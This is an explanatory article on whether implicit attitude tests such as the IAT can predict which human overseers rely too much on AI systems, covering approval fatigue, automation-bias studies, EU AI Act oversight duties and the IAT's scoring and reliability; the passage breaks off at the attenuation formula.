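# Can implicit attitude measures predict how human overseers will rely on AI systems?

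## What does it mean for an overseer to rely too much on AI?

An overseer is a person who checks, approves, corrects or stops what an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces or does. Examples include a radiologist who confirms or overrules a finding that software has marked on a scan, an analyst who signs off a machine-written risk assessment, and a programmer who approves commands before an AI program runs them. Organisations appoint overseers because AI systems make mistakes, but oversight protects people only to the extent that overseers catch those mistakes. Overseers often miss them, and some miss more than others.

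If a test could show in advance which overseers are likely to miss an AI's errors, employers could train or place people accordingly. One candidate is the implicit attitude measure, which infers a person's attitude from how they perform a task instead of asking them about it. The best known is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which times people as they sort words or pictures into categories. Whether such a test can work depends on what it has to predict.

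### Overseers at work

The newest kind of overseer supervises AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and running code, with little direction. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, observe that agents ask their users for permission as they work. Users therefore have to get a job done while guarding against the tool doing it. After enough requests, they stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue.

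Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The 97% is hard to interpret alone, since most requests are probably harmless. A research vendor therefore ran an experiment for the company in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in an artificial environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

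Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had no project of their own to lose, so real developers may be more careful. Each tester also encountered only one dangerous command, so the study gives a good estimate for the group but almost no information for predicting any one person's behaviour.

The overseer's job is changing. Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Anthropic now leaves routine approvals to its automatic check by default but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. If other companies follow, overseers will see fewer but more consequential requests, and a test that predicts careless approvals may not predict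 mistakes in reviewing them.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

The testers may have approved the dangerous command without trusting the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, cautions against treating repeated approval as evidence of trust, because it may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving.

Overreliance is accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance is the opposite error, rejecting output that is right. Reliance itself is acting on an automated system's output or actions, and an observer can record it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, also treat overreliance as an action, separate from any feeling about the system. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust, by contrast,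 as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable.

Older work calls these failures misuse and disuse. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a malfunctioning navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

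An overseer can err by accepting incorrect advice or by rejecting correct advice, so the amount of reliance is a poor guide to its quality. Someone who accepts everything from a system that is right 95% of the time will be right 95% of the time, but will let through every error the system makes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reserves the term "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. A favourable attitude to AI might make a person accept more of both kinds of advice, in which case an attitude test would predict how often they agree with the AI but not whether they can spot its errors.

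Automation bias and complacency are two further terms that describe how overreliance comes about. Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's output too much weight, so that the person follows its errors or misses them. Complacency is checking the system less than its real reliability warrants. Researchers had mostly studied the two separately until Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and proposed that they share a cause in how people allocate attention. Complacency appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. On their account, both experts and novices are susceptible, and simple practice or training does not remove the problem. If they are right, a good part of overreliance depends on the overseer's workload, which no measure of attitude would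 detect.

A monitoring system can also mislead by raising an alarm when nothing is wrong or by staying silent when something is. Some human-factors researchers call acting on an alarm compliance and use reliance only for doing nothing while the system is quiet; in most work on AI advice, reliance covers both. The two behaviours need not go together. Lee and See note that people respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but an operator who has learned to ignore frequent false alarms may still take the system's silence as proof that all is well. The *Royal Majesty*'s crew relied on the absence of an alarm. A single score for "trust in the system" would not distinguish between the two behaviours.

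Lee and See mainly argue that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it. They draw on the psychology of attitudes, in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Any of these steps can fail. For example, an operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Reliance also depends on self-confidence, since a person who doubts the machine may still use it if they doubt their own skill more. Raees and Papangelis add that an overseer may distrust a system but have to rely on it anyway.

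It is uncertain whether people who score high on complacency toward automation monitor it worse or better than others. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who used a questionnaire to measure people's general tendency to be complacent about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high complacency scores detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for people with low scores. Screening out the high scorers would have removed the better monitors. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do.

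### What wrong advice does to trained professionals

The clearest recent example of the behaviour a test would have to predict comes from physicians. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a language model, alongside conventional sources. Half the physicians received recommendations without errors, while the other half received recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. Three physicians then marked the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from.

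The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups looked at the AI's suggestions, although they didn't have to.

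The averages probably understate the gap on cases with flawed advice, because the group that received flawed advice got good advice on half of its cases. If those physicians did as well as the comparison group on the cases with good advice, the whole unadjusted gap of 11.6 points came from the other three cases, where it would be about 23 points. But no group worked without AI, so some of the gap may reflect the loss of helpful advice, with physicians failing on cases they would have failed alone. Showing overreliance in the strict sense requires evidence that people went along with an error they could have caught.

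A simulation in breast imaging comes closer to that. Trainee radiologists assigned each image a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, and chose how to manage the patient. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that when the AI's estimate was wrong, trainees who had identified the right category still changed the patient's management to follow the AI in 19.4% of cases. Accuracy on the category itself did not fall significantly, so how much overreliance a researcher finds depends on which decision they record.

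Some of the variation between people comes from experience. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The simulated system erred far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the percentages will not transfer to practice, but the difference between the groups is large. Employers can already see experience on a CV, so an implicit test would have to improve on the predictions they could make from experience alone.

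### The duty in European law

Automation bias is also a legal term. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14* of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes enabling overseers to stay aware that people may rely on a system's output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. The article does not require anyone to measure overseers' bias or screen people for it.

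*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds the awareness duty difficult to enforce and argues that a focus on providers neglects two causes of the bias, the system's design and the setting in which people use it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, sets the duty's start at 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as those in hiring or policing, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Systems on the market before those dates fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

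### Why an implicit measure appeals

Asking overseers whether they rely too much on a system would be the simplest way to find out, but there are two reasons to doubt their answers.

People may not know that they are relying too much on AI. Lee and See argue that trust is partly a matter of feeling, and that people interpret new behaviour through old impressions without always being aware of it. In gambling experiments they cite, healthy participants' skin conductance changed ahead of risky choices, and they began to avoid those choices, before they could identify them as risky. In another study they cite, people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but then disregarded the automated aids more often. Confidence is no better guide. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians reached the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when an AI aid was correct and 40.0%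 when it was wrong. They felt somewhat more confident with the aid switched on, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and their confidence did not track whether the aid was right.

Overseers may also know that they rely too much on AI but not admit it. Their job is to be vigilant, so if a manager asks whether they check the output carefully, they have good reason to say yes. A timed task that doesn't include this question seems harder to answer strategically.

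Both arguments show that questionnaires have a weakness, but not that a sorting task fixes it. Trust may well involve quick, unexamined feelings, but the IAT may not capture the ones that matter when a wrong diagnosis appears on the screen. The word "implicit" describes how the test works and does not mean that the attitude is unconscious. An overseer who approves a dangerous command because it is the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon may also have no attitude that a test could detect.

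### What would count as prediction

Researchers usually express how well a test predicts behaviour as a correlation, written *r*. Here, the two measures are each overseer's test score and the share of wrong outputs that the overseer accepts. Researchers convert both to distances from the group average, in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread), then multiply each overseer's two distances together and average the products. The result lies between −1 and 1. When *r* is 1, the two measures form a rising straight line on a graph, and the score predicts the behaviour perfectly. When *r* is 0, a straight-line prediction from the score is useless. When *r* is negative, higher scores tend to go with less overreliance.

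The square of *r* is the share of the variation in behaviour that a straight-line prediction from the score accounts for. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9% of the variation, leaving 91% to everything else, including skill, fatigue and luck. The table shows, for different values of *r*, how often the higher scorer of two randomly chosen overseers would be the more overreliant if scores and overreliance both followed a bell curve.

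| *r* | *r* squared | Bet succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 53% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 80% |

How strong a correlation needs to be depends on its use. A researcher may want to know why overseers as a group miss errors, or whether a new screen design helps. Comparing groups is enough for that, as in the physician trial, and even a weak correlation can be a useful clue to the cause if the sample is large.

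Ranking people by how much they overrely on AI is harder. A hospital that wants to give extra training to its most overreliant readers first needs to know that readers differ in a lasting way, which requires observing how each one responds to many wrong outputs. It also needs a score that stays about the same when a person retakes the test. The physician trial was not designed to show this, with three flawed cases per person, and Anthropic's experiment could not show it, with only one dangerous command per tester.

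Decisions about one person, such as whether to keep an analyst from using a system, require the most evidence. They need a cut-off score and an estimate of how often it errs in each direction, based on people whose data weren't used to set it. If a test correlates at 0.3 with overreliance, an employer might use it to take the 20 highest scorers in a staff of 100 off the work. Under the same bell-curve assumption, about 7 of those 20 would be among the 20 most overreliant people on the staff, compared with 4 on average if the employer chose at random. The employer would therefore remove about 13 people who weren't in the most overreliant group and keep about 13 who were.

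## How does an implicit attitude test work, and what does it record?

In the Implicit Association Test (IAT), people sort words into categories using two keys. Sorting is easier when a person associates the categories that share a key, so researchers compare the person's speed under two different pairings of categories. The first published IAT, in 1998, used flowers and insects. People tend to sort faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairings are reversed.

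### A test for AI and humans

*Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard procedure, which has 190 trials in seven blocks. A researcher applying it to AI could use "AI" (Algorithm, Chatbot, Computer, Robot, Software) and "Human" (Adult, Citizen, Individual, Neighbour, Person) as the two target categories. The two attribute categories could be "pleasant" (gift, holiday, joy, rainbow, sunshine) and "unpleasant" (disaster, filth, mould, poison, stench). Words appear on the screen one at a time, and the person presses E if the word belongs to a category on the left or I if it belongs to one on the right.

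| Block | Trials | Left key (E) | Right key (I) | Counts towards the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | AI | Human | No |
| 2 | 20 | pleasant | unpleasant | No |
| 3 | 20 | AI, pleasant | Human, unpleasant | Yes |
| 4 | 40 | AI, pleasant | Human, unpleasant | Yes |
| 5 | 30 | Human | AI | No |
| 6 | 20 | Human, pleasant | AI, unpleasant | Yes |
| 7 | 40 | Human, pleasant | AI, unpleasant | Yes |

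In block 3, people press the left key for Chatbot and gift, and the right key for Citizen and stench. Target words and attribute words alternate, so people have to switch between the two kinds of sorting on every trial. Block 5 gives them time to unlearn the old positions, and in block 6 Chatbot moves to the right key, with stench. Someone who associates unpleasant things more with AI than with humans should be slower in blocks 3 and 4 than in blocks 6 and 7. Half the participants usually get the two pairings in the opposite order. People don't have to agree with a pairing to follow the instructions, according to *IAT Explanation* (2025), a handout from Project Implicit, the non-profit that runs public versions of the test online.

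The words have to be easy to sort. Greenwald and colleagues advise testing them first on people like the intended participants, who should sort them in about 600 to 800 milliseconds (ms) with errors on fewer than 10% of trials. They also advise against attribute words that are linked to one of the targets for reasons other than being pleasant or unpleasant. The list above therefore leaves out "friend", which is linked to people, and "crash", which is linked to computers.

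A test meant to measure trust could still measure liking, even if the researcher replaced "pleasant" and "unpleasant" with "reliable" and "faulty". Being reliable is good and being faulty is bad, so people could sort the words by whether they are positive or negative. Greenwald and colleagues warn of the same problem with contrasts such as smart and dumb.

### From response times to a D score

The usual result of an IAT is the D score, which is based on the difference in average response time between the two pairings. Researchers first discard any trial that took longer than 10 seconds. They exclude a participant if more than 10% of their trials took less than 300 ms, because people who respond that fast are pressing keys without regard to accuracy. All other trials count, including errors. After an error, the person has to press the correct key, and the clock runs until they do. If the software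 stops the clock at the first key press instead, the researcher can replace that time with the average for correct responses in the block plus 600 ms.

The invented times below, in milliseconds, show the calculation with four trials per block instead of 20 or 40. On the 1,350 ms trial, the person made an error and then corrected it. The 600 ms rule would give the same figure, since the other three times in that block average 750 ms, and 750 + 600 = 1,350.

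| | Blocks 3 and 6 | Blocks 4 and 7 |
|---|---|---|
| AI with pleasant | 650, 750, 850, 1,350 (mean 900) | 600, 700, 800, 1,100 (mean 800) |
| AI with unpleasant | 600, 700, 800, 1,100 (mean 800) | 550, 600, 700, 950 (mean 700) |
| Second mean minus first | −100 | −100 |
| Standard deviation of all eight times | 254 | 191 |
| Difference divided by standard deviation | −0.39 | −0.52 |

D is the average of the last two numbers, −0.46. The minus sign means this person sorted faster when AI shared a key with unpleasant words, but a researcher could equally define the score with the signs reversed. The raw difference is 100 ms in both columns, but it contributes more to D in the second because the person's times varied less there. The gap between the pairings also increases the standard deviation, which keeps D roughly between −2 and 2.

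### Liking AI, or liking it more than something else

A D score of −0.46 only compares this person's feelings about AI with their feelings about humans, so it doesn't show that they dislike AI. If one overseer's true feelings were +3 for AI and +4 for humans, and another's were −3 for AI and −2 for humans, the IAT should give both the same score because the gap is the same, even though only the first likes AI.

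A different comparison category can change the result. If the researcher replaced "Human" with "manual work", an overseer who is fond of people but hates checking forms by hand might change from a negative score to a positive one. An overseer usually chooses between the system's answer and their own, and neither contrast quite matches that decision. Comparing working with AI to working without it might be closer. Greenwald and colleagues describe a similar contrast in a study of attitudes to smoking, where the pictures for "non-smoking" were the smoking pictures with the cigarettes left out. A radiology version could show the same scans with and without the AI's marks.

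Making the target category more specific may not help. When the two categories in an IAT share a feature, people seem to ignore it and sort by whatever differs. Greenwald and colleagues report from pilot tests that an IAT contrasting Black women with Black men functions as a gender test. Similarly, an IAT contrasting a hospital's diagnostic AI with its doctors might only measure feelings about machines and people in general, while the overseer has to judge one particular machine.

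Researchers disagree about what a D score of zero means. Greenwald and colleagues take it to mean no preference between the two categories. Blanton and colleagues argued in 2015 that the true point of no preference on race IATs is about half a standard deviation higher, so the tests label too many people as biased. Defenders of the usual reading cite an analysis of 36 studies with 9,808 respondents, which tested a prediction that should hold only if zero does mean no preference. The results matched the prediction almost exactly. Even if the defenders are right, an overseer who scores zero could strongly like both AI and humans or strongly dislike both.

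Other implicit tests are designed to avoid comparing AI with humans. The single-category IAT drops the "Human" category and keeps the other three. AI words share a key with pleasant words in one part of the test and with unpleasant words in the other, and the score again comes from the difference in speed between the two parts.

Evaluative priming measures attitudes without asking people to sort AI words. It builds on a finding from memory research, which *Implicit Social Cognition* (2022) recounts: people respond faster to "nurse" if they have just seen "doctor". In the attitude version, a word or picture about AI appears briefly before a word such as "joy" or "filth", and the person presses a key to say whether the second word is good or bad. If AI items speed up responses to good words and slow down responses to bad ones more than neutral items do, researchers infer a positive attitude.

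The Affect Misattribution Procedure records judgements instead of speed. Participants who don't read Chinese, for example, briefly see a picture and then a Chinese character. They have to ignore the picture and judge whether the character is more or less pleasant than average. If they rate characters as more pleasant after pictures of AI than after neutral pictures, researchers assume that feelings about the pictures influenced the ratings.

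Both picture-based tests still need a baseline, but a grey square is easier to interpret in that role than humanity is. However, Wolsiefer and colleagues found in 2017 that the choice of words or pictures affects the results of indirect measures like these more than it affects the IAT. Greenwald and colleagues conclude that no alternative has proved better than the standard IAT. Greenwald led the team that introduced the IAT, so he isn't a neutral judge, but his co-authors and the experts who commented on drafts included some critics of the test.

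### What "implicit" means

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether an implicit attitude test should be understood as a test of hidden attitudes, as its name suggests. In *Implicit?*, Corneille and Hütter (2020) review how attitude researchers use the word and find several meanings. Some researchers use it to mean indirect, because they infer the attitude from behaviour without asking about it. Others use it to mean automatic, because the reaction arises quickly and without intention. Many, especially in earlier work, also took it to mean unconscious. A reaction can have some of these properties without the others. For example, someone who flinches at a spider reacts automatically but knows that they dislike spiders. A further meaning, associative, belongs to theories in which such reactions come from links in memory and not from reasoned beliefs.

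Greenwald and colleagues now recommend the first meaning because, they argue, researchers can easily agree on whether a measure is direct but not on which mental processes it taps. In 1995, Greenwald and Banaji had instead defined implicit cognition as traces of past experience that people cannot identify correctly by looking inward. Corneille and Hütter show how easily researchers return to this older meaning. They cite a review in which Greenwald and Lai begin with attitudes "of which the actor may lack awareness" and end by advising against reading "implicit" as "unconscious".

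The public and researchers in other fields mostly encounter the stronger claim. Project Implicit's *About the IAT* presents the test as a way to think about "unconscious biases". *Formation and Consequences of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Toward IS* (Bossler, Noeltner and Kroenung, 2025) introduces implicit measures to information systems researchers as a way to reach a person's "true" attitude. Corneille and Hütter would drop the word "implicit". Only its first meaning, "indirect", follows from the test procedure. The other meanings need separate evidence.

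### Can people predict their own scores?

People can partly predict their own IAT scores, which they should be unable to do if the scores came from attitudes they cannot notice. In 2014, Hahn and colleagues asked participants to predict their results on five IATs and then take them. The tests compared Asian, Black and Latino people with White people, celebrities with ordinary people, and children with adults. *Awareness and Calibration* (Goedderz and Hahn, 2024) reports that the median participant's predictions and scores correlated at 0.65.

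Repeated experiments support this result. Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn (2024), in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*, combined 17 repetitions of the experiment and found an average correlation of 0.56 after correction (0.61 in laboratory studies and 0.37 online). Hahn, the original author, ran or closely supervised all 17, so a test by an independent team would be useful. Andreychik, Conlon and colleagues (2023), in *Further Evidence That People Are Aware of Their Implicit Attitudes*, report that people can also predict their results on two other implicit measures.

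These correlations compare each person's five predictions with their five scores. A high correlation means that people knew which of their own preferences were stronger, but not that they knew how they compared with other people. An employer who wants to rank overseers needs predictions that show how people compare with each other, and in the studies of social groups, predictions were less accurate in this respect. Goedderz and Hahn think this is because people avoid harsh words for their own prejudices. They asked 105 German students to predict their results on IATs about baked goods, such as croissants versus plain bread. The students knew which of their own preferences were stronger about as well as people do with social groups, but their predictions better matched how they compared with other students. They were also more willing to call a preference strong. Attitudes to AI are less sensitive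 than racial prejudice, but an overseer whose job is to be vigilant might also describe a strong preference as mild.

This reluctance may also explain why people are often surprised by their IAT results. Goedderz (2023) notes that people who correctly predict the pattern of their scores also underestimate and mislabel those scores.

A person may predict their score correctly by sensing their own reaction, or by working it out from their stated opinions and what they know of their society. The baked-goods study is evidence against cultural knowledge alone, since tastes in bread vary more from person to person. Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn's *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes* (2022) also provides evidence against it, because people's predictions of their own gender-stereotype scores were more accurate than the predictions of randomly chosen others.

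*Awareness of implicit evaluations reexamined* makes the best case that people infer their implicit scores from their stated attitudes. In eight experiments with 6,794 participants, the researchers created attitudes towards unfamiliar targets, pushing what people said in one direction and their implicit scores in the other. On average, people's predictions of their implicit scores followed what they said. The standardised coefficient (similar in scale to a correlation) relating predictions to implicit scores was 0.35 among participants whose stated and implicit attitudes agreed, but only 0.06 among those whose attitudes diverged.

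A smaller experiment suggests the opposite. In *Examining the Processes Underlying Accurate Prediction of Implicit Attitudes*, Andreychik and Bayha (2025) showed some of their 204 participants a new stimulus 30 times, too briefly for them to notice, and did not show it to the rest. Only the exposed participants correctly predicted their implicit evaluation of the stimulus, though they had no conscious memory of it to reason from.

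Whichever explanation is right, people can predict a good part of their scores on familiar subjects, so it is hard to argue that the IAT reveals attitudes they cannot report. Replication Index's *Why You Should Not Trust Your Project Implicit Feedback*, a critical blog post, finds no evidence in more than 20 years of research that the test reveals anything people cannot learn by introspection. The experiments with conflicting attitudes show that scores can differ from self-knowledge, but the researchers had to create that difference. An overseer who has used an AI system for a year has probably formed an opinion of it, and asking them to predict their IAT result could be a simpler alternative to giving them the test.

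### What else moves the score

A D score can also change for reasons that have little to do with attitude, such as a person's general speed. People who respond slowly tend to show larger differences between any two conditions, so a score in raw milliseconds would make them look more biased. Dividing by the standard deviation largely solves this. Cai, Sriram and colleagues (2004), in *The Implicit Association Test's D Measure Can Minimize a Cognitive Skill Confound*, gave 101 students one IAT about race and another about whether delicious things go with happiness. The students' average response time correlated with their scores in milliseconds at 0.49 and 0.65, but with their D scores at only 0.05 and 0.01.

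Skill at the task is harder to rule out. Some people may be better at switching between two kinds of sorting or at holding back the obvious response when the pairing feels wrong. McFarland and Crouch argued in 2002 that this explained why people's scores on IATs about unrelated subjects were correlated. When Cai and colleagues rescored those data with D, the race and "delicious" tests still correlated at 0.38 in one sample and 0.50 in another. In Cai and colleagues' own sample of 101 people, using D reduced the correlation from 0.35 to 0.17, which was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that D can minimise the problem but may not always remove it. That seems fair, although with a sample this small the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.35.

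The skills that affect IAT scores, such as switching tasks and resisting an obvious response, may also help an overseer catch an AI's errors. IAT scores could therefore correlate with overreliance even if the test had not measured any attitude to AI. Researchers could check for this by also giving overseers an unrelated IAT, such as one about flowers and insects. If it predicted overreliance equally well, attitude to AI would not explain the correlation.

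The order of the pairings also affects the score. In Cai and colleagues' race test, the average D was 0.71 when the easier pairing came first and 0.33 when it came second. Greenwald and colleagues reply that the effect is usually small and that giving half the participants each order cancels it out of the group average. But this doesn't remove the effect from the score of one overseer who takes the test once. Project Implicit tells people who get different results from the two orders that the best estimate lies between those results. A person's first IAT also tends to give a more extreme score than later ones.

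Unfamiliar words are a particular problem in a test about AI. According to Greenwald and colleagues, people will wrongly appear to dislike a category if they don't know the words for it. Experienced staff may sort "neural network" at once while newcomers hesitate, so newcomers could look more hostile to AI than they are. But in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced readers did worst when the AI was wrong. Unfamiliar words could therefore make some of the most overreliant people look the most sceptical. Greenwald and colleagues recommend using familiar categories and testing the words beforehand, which works best when participants have similar knowledge of AI. Plainer words such as "computer" and "software" are easier for everyone, but the test would then measure attitudes to technology in general.

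The words also have to be typical of their category. When Govan and Williams used nettles, skunkweed and poison ivy as the flowers and included a butterfly among the insects, the results differed from those with ordinary examples. Using "deepfake" and "killer drone" as examples of AI might also change the results.

A score may reflect what a person has heard about AI rather than what they think of it. Bossler and colleagues describe a theory in which associations come to mind whether or not the person believes them. Someone who meets a friendly dog may still think of an aggressive one. Similarly, someone who has seen many films about murderous machines may link AI with danger while trusting the software they use at work. In 2004, Olson and Fazio tried to reduce this influence by replacing the labels "pleasant" and "unpleasant" with "I like" and "I don't like".

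Defenders of the IAT can point to the prediction studies. Rahmani Azad and colleagues found that people predicted their own results better than others did, which should not happen if scores reflected only shared culture, although shared knowledge did account for part of the pattern. Culture also matters less for ranking overseers than for judging whether they like AI. If all of them have seen the same films, their scores will shift together and the ranking will stay the same, unless some have taken in more of those stories than others.

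## How repeatable is one person's score?

Ranking overseers by their D scores makes sense only if the ranking would be much the same on another day. Psychologists measure repeatability in two ways. Internal consistency is how well the parts of one test session agree, for example whether people who show a large gap between the pairings in half the trials also show it in the other half. Retest reliability is the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions. Both normally range from 0, where scores are pure noise, to 1.

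The IAT has good internal consistency but much weaker retest reliability. In *Implicit Social Cognition*, Greenwald and Lai combined results from 331 samples of people who took implicit tests. The table shows their averages for four of the tests, with the number of results behind each in brackets.

| Measure | Internal consistency | Retest reliability |
|---|---|---|
| IAT | 0.80 (257) | 0.50 (58) |
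| Affect Misattribution Procedure | 0.81 (73) | 0.52 (7) |
| Single-category IAT | 0.76 (33) | 0.25 (7) |
| Evaluative priming | 0.53 (21) | 0.26 (16) |

The alternatives that avoid comparing AI with humans are therefore no more repeatable than the IAT, and two seem less repeatable. But some of these averages come from very few results. The figure of 0.25 for the single-category IAT may be too low, since the closely related single-target IAT has a retest reliability of 0.43.

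Newer studies show that retest reliability varies from one version of a test to another. *Development and initial validation of the implicit internalized sexual orientation stigma* reports values between 0.46 and 0.67 for different scales of one Affect Misattribution Procedure. In *A multi-faceted approach to the study of the relationship*, Atzeni, Castelli and colleagues (2026) gave Italian students a self-esteem IAT twice, about a week apart, and its retest reliability was only 0.30. The students' answers to a standard self-esteem questionnaire correlated at 0.86 over the same week, although some students may have remembered their first answers.

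No IAT about AI or robots seems to have a published retest figure. Until one does, 0.50 is a reasonable guess, but a new test with poorly chosen words could easily do worse.

### Why a test can agree with itself today and not next month

Greenwald and colleagues interpret the two averages as shares of the variation in scores. By their interpretation, 80% of the variation on a single day is systematic and 20% is noise, such as a slip of the finger. Only 50% of the variation lasts from one occasion to another, so 30% of it is consistent throughout a session but does not carry over to the next.

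An overseer who reads about an AI mistake at breakfast might be slow to pair AI with pleasant words all morning. The two halves of a test taken that morning would give similar scores, but both would differ from the score a month later. The order of the pairings could have the same effect, since it influences the whole session and may be different next time.

Greenwald and Lai found that retest reliability at the longest intervals was similar to retest reliability within two days. If people's attitudes were slowly changing over the month, the correlation between sessions should keep falling as the gap grows. Most of the disagreement between two sessions therefore seems to appear within the first two days.

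### Which parts of the performance repeat

A person's IAT performance depends on both skill and associations, which may not be equally stable. Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2023), in *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes*, separated them using data from 2,036 people who took a race IAT twice, minutes to two years apart. Their main model explains each person's correct and incorrect key presses through several processes. Associations, such as White with good, bias the person towards one key. Detection is the ability to work out which key is correct. If the person detects the correct key but an association favours the other one, they may or may not override the association. If none of these processes determines the response, the person guesses.

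People's skill at sorting (detection) was more stable than the associations the IAT is supposed to measure. Detection had a correlation of 0.52 between the two occasions, compared with 0.32 for the association of White with good and 0.10 for that of Black with bad. The correlation was 0.16 for holding associations back and about zero for guessing. A second model, with different assumptions, gave a similar pattern, with correlations of 0.44 to 0.49 for accuracy and 0.23 for associations.

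The associations may really change, or the model may measure them badly. Elder and colleagues simulated responses from each person's estimated values and checked whether the model could recover those values. It recovered detection well (0.87) but associations only moderately (0.59), so poor measurement remains a possible explanation. In the largest dataset, with 1,240 people, the model recovered associations much better, at around 0.8, yet they still correlated at only 0.10 to 0.14 between tests. Elder and colleagues suggest that associations depend on context, but everyone in that dataset took both tests in one browser session, so their surroundings can have changed little.

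The model also uses only errors and ignores speed, which largely determines the D score, so these figures do not apply directly to D scores. They still make it more important to give overseers an unrelated IAT for comparison. If a score predicted overreliance months later, stable sorting skill could be part of the reason.

### What one score says about one overseer

The standard error of measurement expresses how far a person's score is likely to be from the average they would get over many repetitions. The formula is:

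standard error = standard deviation of scores × √(1 − reliability)

With a retest reliability of 0.50, the standard error is about 0.71 standard deviations. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 1.4 standard deviations. If D scores in a group of overseers have a standard deviation of 0.43, the margin is about ±0.60. For the overseer in the earlier example, who scored −0.46, the interval runs from −1.06 to 0.14. That person might have anything from a strong preference for humans over AI to a slight preference for AI.

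Cummins and Hussey (2026), in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, estimated the uncertainty in each person's score without assuming that it is the same for everyone. They randomly resampled each person's own trials 2,000 times and measured how much the score varied. On a race IAT, a D score of 0 had an interval from −0.38 to 0.38, and a score of 0.35 had an interval from 0.02 to 0.68. Project Implicit used to tell people with a score of 0.35 that they had a moderate bias, but it has since changed its feedback. Cummins and Hussey welcome the change because such a score may mean almost no bias or a strong one.

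Even these intervals are too narrow for an employer, because they come from trials within one session and omit changes between days. The IAT was still the most precise of the six implicit tests compared. It could distinguish two people's scores 30 percentage points more often than the Affect Misattribution Procedure and 42 points more often than evaluative priming.

Rankings are also unstable. Suppose an employer tests 100 overseers, picks the 20 with the highest scores and tests everyone again. If scores follow a bell curve and retest reliability is 0.50, only about 9 of the 20 (44%) will be in the top 20 the second time, and about 4 will be in the lower half of the full group.

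Greenwald and Lai, who generally defend implicit tests, accept that this rules out diagnosing individuals from one session. They discuss a study by Nock and colleagues in which an IAT that paired the self with death or suicide predicted the odds of a suicide attempt over the next six months. They consider it a success for research, but say a clinician could not justifiably use a single score to predict whether a particular patient is about to attempt suicide. Nor could an employer justifiably use one to predict how a particular overseer will rely on an AI system.

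### How noise limits prediction

Noise in a test also weakens its correlation with anything else. The attenuation formula shows by how much:

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the behaviour)

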